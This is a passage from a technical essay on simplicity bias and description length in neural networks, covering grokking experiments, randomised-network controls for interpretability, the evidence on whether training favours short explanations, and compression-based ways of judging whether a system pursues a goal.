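Capacity matters partly because it affects how quickly a network memorises. Memorising the answers takes about 37 passes when they take up a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they take up half. The slower memorisation can give the network time to find the general method first.

For each of ten primes between 97 and 139, Song and Ye looked for the smallest network that consistently grokked, meaning that all ten seeds memorised before they solved new problems. They compared its size with the predicted size, at which the two learning times are equal. The rank correlation was 0.988, although grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. Including the point where the learning times are equal also gave significantly better predictions than using capacity alone.

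This evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. It covers only ten primes, and the general learning time and the start of grokking aren't independent because both come from the same record of test accuracy. Song and Ye's comparison for modular addition was much smaller, combining five primes for addition with one for division. In that comparison, learning times did not detectably improve a prediction from capacity. Six cases are too few to rule out an effect of speed, so it remains open whether speed or capacity decides the outcome for addition. When Song and Ye varied the number of layers, they could make the comparison in only 2 of 25 cases.

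A prediction for larger primes gives some independent support. Curves fitted to the first ten primes implied that above p ≈ 168, with a wide 95% interval of 149 to 193, memorising would not be faster at any network size, so no network would consistently grok. Five networks still grokked consistently at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none of those tested did at 193, 197 or 199. Reducing the training set at p = 197 to 40% of the problems made consistent grokking return, as the theory predicts when there is less to memorise.

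### Randomised networks as a control

A measure can differ between two networks for reasons unrelated to their mechanisms. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in them, because the standard analysis tested a very large number of regions without correcting for chance findings. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that many methods for explaining neural networks similarly produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights.

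Their remedy is to apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies of it, and then compare the scores. If r of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, the probability of a result this good arising by chance is estimated as

(1 + r) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 0.095 and the finding is no longer significant. Twenty copies are therefore too few to distinguish a strong result from a barely significant one.

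Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes:

| What the probe predicted | Network | Result against guessing | Result against 20 randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT, a 2018 language model | Every layer did much better | No layer was significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Positive findings in many layers | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
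| Where places are on the map | Pythia-160M | Even the embeddings did much better | The final layers were significantly better |

The test of the map randomised only the layers above the embeddings, so it measured what those layers had added. The meaning of a positive result depends on what is randomised. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered at all, while shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could have succeeded by fitting noise.

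Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test "a very low bar" because a method can pass and still fail to distinguish two explanations that fit equally well. They tested only probes. Complexity measures need similar controls, and modular addition makes stricter ones possible.

A measure should give different values for the two known mechanisms when everything else is the same. The experiments above didn't fully keep everything else the same. Varma and colleagues and the hackathon researchers made networks memorise by training them on random answers, so the networks differed in their task as well as their mechanism. DeMoss and colleagues compared networks at different points in training or with different regularisation.

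The 200 networks that Varma and colleagues trained near the critical dataset size would allow a fairer comparison. All had the same task and design, but some learned to compute the sum while others kept memorising. If a measure still separated the two groups among networks trained on the same number of problems, it would reflect something closer to the mechanism.

The difference between mechanisms should also be larger than the variation between seeds. Efficiency doesn't always meet this standard, since its values for the two mechanisms overlap. The λ estimates look better, varying by about 10% at the largest p. DeMoss and colleagues show the standard error of the mean over six seeds, which is less than half the standard deviation between individual networks, so a clear difference between averages may not be enough to classify a single network.

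Finally, a measure should not indicate a mechanism in an untrained network. Capacity fails this test because it is the same before and after training. Compressed size can also mislead. An untrained network that gives all 113 answers about the same probability has a loss of about 4.7. Rounding all of its weights to zero would barely change the loss, so the network would compress to almost nothing. A small file can mean that a network has learned a simple method or nothing at all, and we need its accuracy to know which.

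Spectral exponents can usually distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, but not from a copy of the trained network with the rows of its weight matrices shuffled. The controls should therefore include shuffled copies as well as untrained networks.

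## Whether training favours the shorter explanation

Researchers know how networks do modular addition because they have reverse-engineered some of them. When nobody has done this for a network, the fact that one mechanism has a shorter description is evidence that the network learned it only if training tends to produce networks that fit short explanations.

Suppose explanations A and B both fit everything anyone has seen a network do. By Bayes' rule, the observations then leave the odds between them unchanged, so the odds depend only on the prior. Here the prior P(A) is the probability that this training procedure produces a network that works as A describes. We can write the effect of length on it as

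log2 [P(A) / P(B)] = a × (L(B) − L(A)) + b

where a is the number of bits of odds that each bit of length is worth, and b covers every other way in which the procedure favours A over B. Treating a description length directly as a probability assumes that a = 1 and b = 0.

If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a 40-bit explanation A is 1,024 times as likely as a 50-bit explanation B. Now suppose A needs two layers to work together while B needs only one, so random starting weights lead to A less often, relative to B, than length alone would predict. If this reduces the odds of A over B by a factor of 1,024, the correction b is −10 bits and the two explanations are equally likely. If b is −13, B is eight times as likely as A.

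Small changes to training can shift the odds between two mechanisms by several bits. In Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting experiments, starting the second layer at a slightly larger scale raised the odds of a two-stage network from −1.5 bits to at least 5 bits (with 95% confidence), although neither mechanism's description changed.

### Measuring the prior

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured a prior of this kind directly. Their networks take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions. They gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. To estimate a function's complexity K, they wrote its 128 answers as a string and measured how well the string compresses. The probability of a function stayed below a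 limit that falls exponentially with K:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + constant)

Complex functions are therefore always improbable. Simple functions can be improbable too, because this is only an upper limit.

Training largely preserved the bias towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit the training data perfectly. The proportions of simple and complex functions that the networks learned were close to those Bayes' rule predicts from the measured prior.

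In networks with tanh activation functions, larger initial weights weaken the bias by making complex functions more common. When the standard deviation of these weights was 8 instead of 1, trained networks made many more mistakes on the other 64 inputs if the target function was simple. Even then, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

Even such a strong preference can fail to make simple functions more likely overall, because there are so many more complex ones. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If a = 1, each extra bit also halves the probability of any one function, so the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If a = 0.5, a function that is 10 bits more complex is 32 times less probable, but there are 1,024 times as many functions at that level, so the level as a whole is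 32 times more probable. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), describes the usual bias as exactly counteracting the growth in the number of functions.

This is good evidence that functions with short descriptions have an advantage in small networks with ordinary initial weights. But K depends only on a function's outputs, so two mechanisms that always give the same outputs have the same K, and a prior over functions can't help choose between them.

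### Predicting when a network will switch

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a two-part code predicts which explanation a network learns. The networks classified coloured images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was 5 or more. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour did so 75% of the time. Colour is easier to learn, but it leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label.

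For N training examples, the total cost of a predictor is

cost = L(predictor) + N × (average loss per example)

To estimate L for each feature, Marty and colleagues scrambled the other features, trained networks on more and more examples, and measured the area between the loss curve and the final loss, as in the rough estimate of epiplexity. They then calculated which predictor had the lowest total description length at each dataset size, and trained ordinary networks on datasets of those sizes. They tested which feature each network relied on by shuffling one feature at a time across the test images and measuring how far accuracy fell.

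The cost formula implies that the cheapest predictor changes when

N = (difference in length) / (difference in loss per example)

For example, if the colour rule took 50 bits and the shape rule took 2,000, the shape rule would start to give the shorter total description at about 1,950 / 0.81 ≈ 2,400 examples. Below that number, its better predictions save fewer bits than its extra length adds. More data can therefore make the longer explanation both the better compression of the labels and the right account of what the network does.

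In a second experiment, more data made networks less reliable. The shape now gave the right answer only 85% of the time. Each image also had one of 100 random watermark patterns, which showed which of two sources it came from. The meaning of the colours depended on the source, so watermark and colour together gave the answer exactly, but a network had to memorise the patterns to use them. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark with more data. A network that had switched would fail on images from a new source.

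Across many versions of these tasks, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Making colour less reliable made the networks switch to shape earlier, and adding watermark patterns made them switch to the watermark later. The networks changed more gradually than the theory predicts, probably because they can use two features at once.

The main weakness of this evidence is that "short" means "quickly learned by the same kind of network". The experiments show that how quickly a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when both are available, but they don't show that a rule with a short program is quick to learn. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and the images were simple.

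### When the amount of data does not matter

If two explanations have the same loss on the training data, the amount of data does not affect their ranking. EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED fit the data equally well, so if NESTED was the longer rule, an ideal compressor would not have chosen it even with a million more strings of the same kind.

A few exceptions would be enough to change this. Suppose NESTED is 20 bits longer, half of the strings have equal counts, and one string in 10,000 is an exception like `())(`. Encoding these exceptions under EQUAL-COUNT takes about 0.0014 bits per string, so NESTED gives the shorter total description after about 15,000 strings. A dataset of that size would contain only one or two exceptions, and a real network might not change its mechanism because of so few.

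### How much each bit counts

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, estimated how strongly training penalises complexity in transformers. In one of their tasks, each training sequence lists balls drawn from one of D urns, each with its own mix of colours. To predict the next ball, a network can memorise the D urns and work out which one the sequence came from, or it can count the colours so far, which also works for new urns. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns, but the description of the memorising strategy gets longer as D grows.

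Wurgaft and colleagues model the odds of memorising over counting after N training steps as

log odds = γ × N^(1−α) × (difference in loss) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_C^β)

K_M and K_C are the compressed sizes of the programs for memorising and counting, including any data they store. Each training step uses new sequences, so N also measures the amount of data. Evidence accumulates more slowly as training goes on because of the exponent 1 − α.

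They fitted only α, β and γ for each setting, using the networks' predictions at points in 11 training runs. They calculated the probability that the model assigns to memorising and compared it with how close each network was to the memorising predictor. The correlations were 0.98 or higher in all three types of task. Networks often counted at first and memorised later, the reverse of the order in grokking. This fits the formula, because the simpler method has the advantage until the longer method's better predictions outweigh its extra length.

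Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed. If there were so many urns that both methods made nearly the same predictions, the switch might never happen.

The fitted β determines how much a difference in length counts. Suppose counting takes 1,000 bits and memorising takes 10,000:

| β | Penalty for memorising, in bits of odds |
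|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 68 |
| 0.3 | 8 |

β fell exponentially as Wurgaft and colleagues widened the networks' feed-forward layers, so the same difference in length counted for less in larger networks. Someone who measured β in a small network and applied it to a large one would be too confident in the shorter explanation. Wurgaft and colleagues also say that raising K to a power is a simplistic way to relate a program's length to the cost of implementing it in a transformer. The close fit supports the formula for two methods that these networks readily learn, but it doesn't establish the formula for others.

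Networks can also prefer simple explanations of the examples in a prompt. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2024) argues that training a model to predict the next token already minimises the prequential code length of the data in its prompts. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues trained transformers on random sequences of two kinds, one where each symbol depended on the previous symbol and one where it depended on the previous three. A rule that uses three symbols can also describe the first kind, but the transformers used only the previous symbol when that was enough. GPT-4 also favoured the simpler rule when its examples fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits". Half of the transformers' training sequences were of the simpler kind, however, and these results concern how a model chooses among methods it already has,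 so they are weaker evidence about which methods training creates.

### Short solutions that training abandons

If training favours short solutions, a network that starts at one should stay there. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* with small recurrent networks that solve six language tasks perfectly, meaning that their predicted probabilities for the next symbol of a string match the true ones. They built some of these networks by hand and took others from earlier searches.

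Abudy and colleagues compared four objectives. One was minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to encode the network and about 500 training strings. The other three were the training loss alone, the loss plus a penalty on the absolute values of the weights (L1), and the loss plus a penalty on their squares (L2). Gradient descent can't minimise this version of MDL because the number of bits changes in jumps, so they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score better.

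The table gives the size of the selected network in bits for four of the tasks. The percentages show how far its test loss was from the theoretical optimum.

| Task | Starting network | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested parentheses | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) | 353 (15.1%) |
| Two kinds of nested brackets | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) | 1,757 (12.5%) |
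| Nested sums | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) | 3,004 (7.0%) |
| A fragment of English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

The minimum description length (MDL) objective kept the short solutions or made them shorter. The other objectives replaced them with longer networks that fitted the training strings better but new strings worse. The usual penalties limit the size of the weights but not how much information their digits contain.

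Even MDL did not always keep the correct solution. On the task with two kinds of brackets, it selected a 327-bit network that made slightly worse predictions than the original. The shortest perfect network that Abudy and colleagues found for this task, in a search that changed only the weights, took 490 bits. The imperfect network was therefore 163 bits shorter, while encoding the training strings with it took only about 9 more bits. At that rate, the correct network would need about 19 times as much training data to have the lower combined length.

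Abudy and colleagues also tried gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, on three of the tasks. With no penalty, the weights for nested parentheses grew from 148 bits to about 4,900, but the gap from the optimal test loss rose only from 0.8% to 1.0%. The increase in bits is partly due to how they encode weights. They write each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 is short, but a slight change to 0.10003 gives 10,003/100,000, which takes many more bits. A network whose weights have all moved a little could still be using the same method.

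With L1 or L2, the gap rose to between 4% and 5%. But Abudy and colleagues used only one random seed and one penalty strength, and that penalty was strong enough to worsen the fit to the training strings too. A weaker penalty might have done less damage. The gradient descent results therefore show that training doesn't keep the weights short when they are written in this code, but they are weak evidence that it abandons short mechanisms.

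### Short solutions that training does not find

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) put description length in a form that gradient descent can minimise. They prove that there are training objectives for transformers with a minimum within a constant of the best achievable compression, as the transformers' size and running time increase. One of these objectives is a variational code that also saves bits by grouping weights around a few shared values.

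They tested this objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 symbols, and the test strings had 21 to 40. They trained 42-layer transformers from random weights and compared them with one whose weights they had set using a compiler. The compiled transformer reads one symbol per layer and flips its answer at every 1.

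| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit to the labels only | Not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Set by compiler | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three transformers got every training string right. Listing the training labels would take at most 100,000 bits, so the description that training found from random weights was 28 times as long as a lookup table. The objective strongly favoured the 870-bit solution, but the optimiser didn't reach it. If we treated length as a prior with a = 1 and b = 0, the difference of 2.8 million bits would make us wrongly conclude, with near certainty, that the trained network computes parity.

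The same problem appeared in a much smaller network that only had to copy four bits. A solution with weights set by hand took 99 bits to describe, while the best solution found by training took 337. The hand-set solution uses only three weight values (20, 0 and −10). In training, the shared values merged into one broad cluster, so sharply separated weights took many bits to describe.

These are failures of particular optimisers and settings. Shaw and colleagues used the optimiser Adam, and replacing it with plain stochastic gradient descent made the fit to the parity labels much worse. They did not try every way of choosing the initial weights, so another procedure might find the short solution. Until one does, we can infer little from the solution's length about what a trained transformer has learned.

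### Why the studies disagree

The studies use different definitions of "short", and some of these already take account of what a network can learn.

| Study | What counts as short | Did training favour it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues | A function whose answers compress well | Yes, but less with large initial weights |
| Marty and colleagues | A feature that the network learns from few examples | Yes, until a longer predictor saved enough bits on the labels |
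| Wurgaft and colleagues | A small program, including its stored data | Yes, by an amount that depended on the network's width |
| Abudy and colleagues | Weights that are simple fractions, in a small network | Not with the usual penalties |
| Shaw and colleagues | Weights that share a few values or need little precision | Not from random starting weights |

Marty and colleagues would assign a long description to any feature that their networks learn slowly, even if a short program could compute it. By their measure, parity would be complex for the transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained. The two studies are therefore compatible. Marty and colleagues predict a network's choice from how easily it learns each option, while Shaw and colleagues find that a function with a short description can be very hard to learn.

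Mingard and colleagues' results are also compatible with the failure on parity, because their limit allows a simple function to be improbable. In the first formula, a may be positive for many pairs of explanations while b is very negative for a solution that training can't reach. The architecture and initial weights affect both numbers. The amount of data has a separate effect, through the difference in fit.

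To test whether training can reach the short explanation, one can change the data so that only that explanation fits. For the parentheses task, this would mean adding strings such as `())(` with the labels NESTED gives them. If networks of the same design then learn NESTED from random weights, training can at least reach it. If they repeatedly fail, NESTED's short description is no reason to expect a network trained on the original data to have learned it.

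### How much weight a length gap deserves

If someone has trained many networks of the same design on the same data and found out what each one learned, the share that learned each rule is the prior for a new network. The length of a rule should get no further weight, because those shares already include any effect it has. In the parentheses experiments, the shares of earlier networks that learned EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED are a better starting point for a new network than the number of symbols in each rule.

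If the training bias is only partly known, we can estimate ranges for a and b from similar networks whose mechanisms are known. We first subtract from the length gap any bits that a reasonable change of reference language could remove. The log odds in favour of the shorter explanation are then a times the remaining gap, plus b, and we can rely only on the value given by the lowest plausible a and b. Suppose a is between 0.5 and 1, and b is between −10 and 10. A remaining gap of 10 bits gives log odds between −5 and 20 bits, so either explanation could be more likely. A gap of 40 bits gives at least 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. These ranges apply only if training can reach both solutions, and they should be wider if the known networks differ much in size from the new one. If one explanation fits the training data better, we also have to include the difference in fit, which can reverse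 the result as the dataset grows.

If we know nothing about whether training favours shorter explanations, the difference in length between two explanations shouldn't change their odds, even if it is millions of bits. It can still help us decide what to test first, since a short explanation usually makes definite predictions that are easy to check.

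## Deciding whether a system pursues a goal

Researchers have applied description length most directly to disputes over whether a system pursues a goal or merely reacts to its inputs. A thermostat can be described as trying to keep the room at a set temperature or as turning on the heating whenever the room is colder than that, and the two descriptions are about equally long. For a network that plays Go well, however, "it tries to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

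The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues describe a device by its input-output mapping, which gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. They describe an agent by the function it optimises, and predict its next action by working out which actions would best serve that function in its environment.

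Let x be the inputs and y the outputs. M_d(y|x) is the average probability that all the devices under consideration give to the outputs, weighted by their priors, and M_g(y|x) is the same average for agents. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y|x) / (M_g(y|x) + M_d(y|x))

Describing the outputs takes −log2 M_g bits if the system is treated as an agent and −log2 M_d bits if it is treated as a device. Each bit of difference doubles the odds in favour of the shorter description.

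Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a maze with four coloured balloons. A device can react only to its last move and to whatever is directly ahead (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons), which makes 24 possible situations. In each situation, every way of assigning probabilities to the four moves is treated as equally likely beforehand. The device description therefore gives a move the probability (a + 1)/(b + 4), where b is the number of times the triangle has been in that situation and a is the number of times it made that move there.

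An agent wants to reach one of four balloons, each with a prior probability of 1/4 of being its target. It makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The prior over ε is uniform.

Suppose the triangle starts out facing right and follows the only shortest route to the magenta balloon, which takes seven moves. If the cell ahead is empty before every move, the device's situation depends only on the last move:

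| Move | Last move | Probability for a device |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1/4 |
| Right | Right | 2/5 |
| Up | Right | 1/6 |
| Up | Up | 1/4 |
| Right | Up | 1/5 |
| Right | Right | 3/7 |
| Up | Right | 2/8 |

The product is 1/11,200, so the device description takes 13.5 bits. For the agent, specifying the magenta balloon takes 2 bits. The probability of seven best moves in a row, averaged over ε, is 1/8, which takes another 3 bits. The agent description therefore takes at most 5 bits, so an agent is at least 350 times as likely as a device.

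If the seven moves had led straight down a corridor to the balloon, the device description would take only 8.4 bits, and the odds would fall to about 10 to 1. The result also depends on how many goals the observer considers. With 1,000 equally likely goals, only one of which fits, the agent description takes 13 bits. The two descriptions are then almost equally long for the winding route, and the device description is shorter for the straight one.

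The results of the experiments, converted to bits, were:

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 moves | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Going to the magenta balloon as fast as possible | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Taking 66 moves to reach the blue balloon, 36 moves away | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Heading for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 93.0 | 43.7 |
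| Making 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 |

Most of these results match what a person would say. For the change of balloon, Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals. Without that option, the agent description takes 132.9 bits, and the triangle looks like a device.

A weakness of the formula is that it assumes one of the two descriptions is right. For the random moves, it gives the device description a probability of 92%, even though neither description compresses them, since listing 100 moves with four options each takes only 200 bits.

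A system can also count as an agent without planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching through future moves. The goal is a short description of what the network does, but this doesn't show that the network represents the goal or works out how to reach it.

### When a device may contain a planner

The triangle's devices were simple tables. In the general version of the theory, a device can be any program, with a prior of 2^(−length). Such a program can contain a planning procedure and a goal, and output whatever the procedure recommends. Any agent can therefore be described as a device by adding the length of the planning procedure, which is the same for every goal. An agent description can never be shorter than the best device description by more than this constant.

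Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior, which also penalises devices for long running times. But if agents aren't penalised for planning, almost everything may look like an agent, since any device can be redescribed as an agent whose goal is to do what that device does. To compensate, they suggest counting the bits of a goal twice. An imitation goal of 1,000 bits then counts as 2,000, which is more than the device it imitates. But a genuine goal of 100 bits also counts as 200, and critics object that the rule is ad hoc and may penalise real goals.

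Critics also worry about trivial goals. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it seems to fit any behaviour. The formula largely deals with this case, because an agent with four equally good moves picks each with probability 1/4. Describing the agent's moves using a constant reward therefore takes at least 2 bits per move, which saves nothing over listing them.

The objection to how the formula treats mistakes is more serious. An average chess player facing a grandmaster is clearly trying to win, but makes many poor moves because of limited foresight and false beliefs about the position. A model that allows only random mistakes could classify the player as a device, or another goal could fit the moves better. The researchers also chose the four candidate goals by hand, so the experiments avoided the problem of searching for goals.

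Another proposal builds the comparison into the definition of goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed by g bits if, for some goal, every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that achieves the goal at least as well as the system does takes at least g bits more to describe than the goal and the beliefs required by the goal-based description combined. This excludes a system that always presses the same button, because a very short policy can achieve any goal of pressing the button, so g is close to zero.

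### Comparing a goal with chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random behaviour instead of with a device. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a single decision, they predict that an agent with utility function U takes action a with probability

π_β(a) ∝ exp(β × expected U after a)

At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β increases it picks the best action more reliably. MEG uses the β that best predicts the behaviour, and measures how many bits this saves compared with giving every action the same probability.

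Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction takes 0.72 bits per move, compared with 1 bit for a random guess, so the MEG is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always moves away from it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give a negative score to a mouse that avoids the cheese.

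MEG avoids the imitation goal by measuring utility over chosen outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up, rather than over actions. If actions count as outcomes, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. A high score also shows only that a goal predicts behaviour better than chance, and a simple reactive rule might predict it just as well.

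Their experiments used a small grid with a cliff along the top and wind that sometimes pushed the system towards it. As they made the system's actions more random, its MEG fell towards zero. They then tested policies that were optimal for goal regions of one to four squares. MEG for the true goal fell as the region grew, because success by accident became easier. When they searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, MEG stayed high. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its actions better.

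The measure can also make a means look like an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one outcome only through another, it is, by this measure, at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. For example, a system that aims at something next week and can influence it only through the state of the world tomorrow will seem to aim at that state.

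*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its objections concern odd cases, such as a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. MEG gives the mouse a score of zero there, which seems right. The paper is more persuasive about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and we can't tell which from one maze.

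McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system behaves optimally for some combination of goal and beliefs, if trivial combinations count. There are often many such combinations. The fact that a system can be described as pursuing a goal is therefore no evidence that it does, although an unusually short description of this kind may be evidence.

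### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The methods so far make assumptions about how a system turns its goal into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what one can infer without such assumptions. They were interested in inferring people's preferences from their behavior when people are systematically irrational.

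We can split a policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the system's skill and biases. A pair is compatible with the observed behaviour if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, since we can always choose a planner that returns π whatever the reward function.

One might hope that the true pair is simpler than the others. For a mouse that always moves towards cheese, here are four compatible pairs:

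| Pair | Planner | Reward | How to help the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Picks the best move | 1 for getting the cheese | Bring cheese |
| Greedy | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever move the mouse's policy prescribes | Let it follow its policy |
| Indifferent | Moves towards the cheese whatever the reward is | Always 0 | Nothing makes a difference |
| Reversed | Picks the worst move | −1 for getting the cheese | Take the cheese away |

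The greedy and indifferent pairs are nearly as short as any compatible pair can be. The argument is as follows:

1. Take the shortest compatible pair (p, R), and suppose it takes K bits.
2. Add an instruction to run p on R. The program now produces π.
3. To get the greedy pair, add a rule that gives a reward of 1 when an action matches π and 0 otherwise, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
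4. To get the indifferent pair, add a planner that ignores its input and returns π, and a reward of zero.

The added instructions have a fixed length, however complicated π is. If they add at most c bits, each of these pairs takes between K and K + c bits. The same holds for the reversed greedy pair, in which the reward is −1 for following the policy and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

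We can also reverse the intended pair. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p does with its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Reversing both signs takes only a few instructions, so the intended pair and its reverse differ in length by at most c. Unlike the guarantee for the greedy and indifferent pairs, this one does not show that the reversed pair is close in length to the shortest pair unless the intended pair is too.

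The size of c depends on the language, as in the invariance theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which the added instructions are short.

### How much the theorem establishes

A pair within c bits of the shortest may still not be the shortest. If the intended pair were 10 bits shorter than the others, a prior of 2^(−length) would still strongly favour it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue that the intended pair is much longer than the greedy and indifferent ones, but they call this a conjecture.

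Their main reason is that the intended pair contains more information than the policy. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for chocolate or wine. The policy includes this behaviour, but the intended pair also determines how far that behaviour departs from what people want. If no short program can calculate such biases from the policy, the intended pair must be longer than the policy.

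Critics reply that the intended pair could be the shortest way to produce the policy, in which case the greedy and indifferent pairs would contain it and be slightly longer. They add that a similar argument would undermine physics, because one can always replace the laws of nature with a law that does nothing and put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions. Defenders answer that physicists mainly want predictions, while someone who wants to serve a person's preferences needs the right pair even after predicting everything the person will do.

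The critics are right that nobody has proved the intended pair to be longer, but their argument does less to rule out the reversed pair. A planner that minimises costs is about as easy to write as one that maximises rewards, so a small change of language can determine which is shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity leaves the indifferent pair, whose reward is always zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity leaves the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes both pairs, but it doesn't exclude a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

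### How the two results fit together

Orseau and colleagues compare goal-based descriptions with direct ones, while Armstrong and Mindermann compare goal-based descriptions with one another. A system can therefore clearly count as an agent under the first comparison even if the second leaves its goal undetermined.

We can measure this in bits for the triangle's winding route. Suppose we also allow agents that get a reward of −1 for reaching a balloon and pick the worst move with probability 1 − ε. The one that hates the magenta balloon makes exactly the same predictions as the original agent that wants it. If we divide the prior equally between the two kinds of agent, each description takes 6 bits. Together they still give the seven moves a probability of 1/32, so the odds against a device remain 350 to 1. The odds between wanting the balloon and hating it stay even however long we watch.

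Compression counts against the greedy and indifferent pairs if the language is narrow enough. Both pairs contain a direct description of the policy. If that description has to be a table of reactions, as for the triangle's devices, the pairs are at least about as long as the device description, so evidence against a device is also evidence against them. But if the direct description may be any program, it can contain the intended planner and reward, which brings both pairs within c bits of the shortest pair again. The agent description can then no longer be more than a constant shorter than the device description.

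A shorter goal-based description therefore shows that some goal, combined with some way of pursuing it, summarises the behaviour better than the direct descriptions we allowed. We need further assumptions to identify which goal it is.

### Assumptions that identify the goal

The most common assumption is a fixed planner. If we assume that the triangle usually picks the best move, we can rule out the reversed agent and conclude that the magenta balloon is the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, usually assumes that people act optimally apart from random errors. If this assumption is wrong, the method treats systematic mistakes as preferences. For example, it might infer that a chess player who keeps falling for the same trap prefers to lose pieces.

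Independent evidence about a system's abilities makes the choice of planner less arbitrary. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method that first measures what an agent can do in controlled environments, then compares its behaviour with the best it could achieve given those abilities. Failing to achieve a goal then counts as evidence against the agent pursuing it only if the agent could have succeeded.

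Once the planner is fixed, changing the environment helps distinguish between possible goals. If we move the magenta balloon and the triangle follows it, the triangle was not just heading for that corner of the maze. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of rules for the environment removes this kind of ambiguity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines such controlled changes with probes of the agent's internal representations.

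When the planner is unknown, changing the environment isn't enough to identify the goal. The theorem already assumes we know what the system would do in every situation, and every compatible pair of planner and goal predicts the same behavior, so the reversed agent would also follow the magenta balloon.

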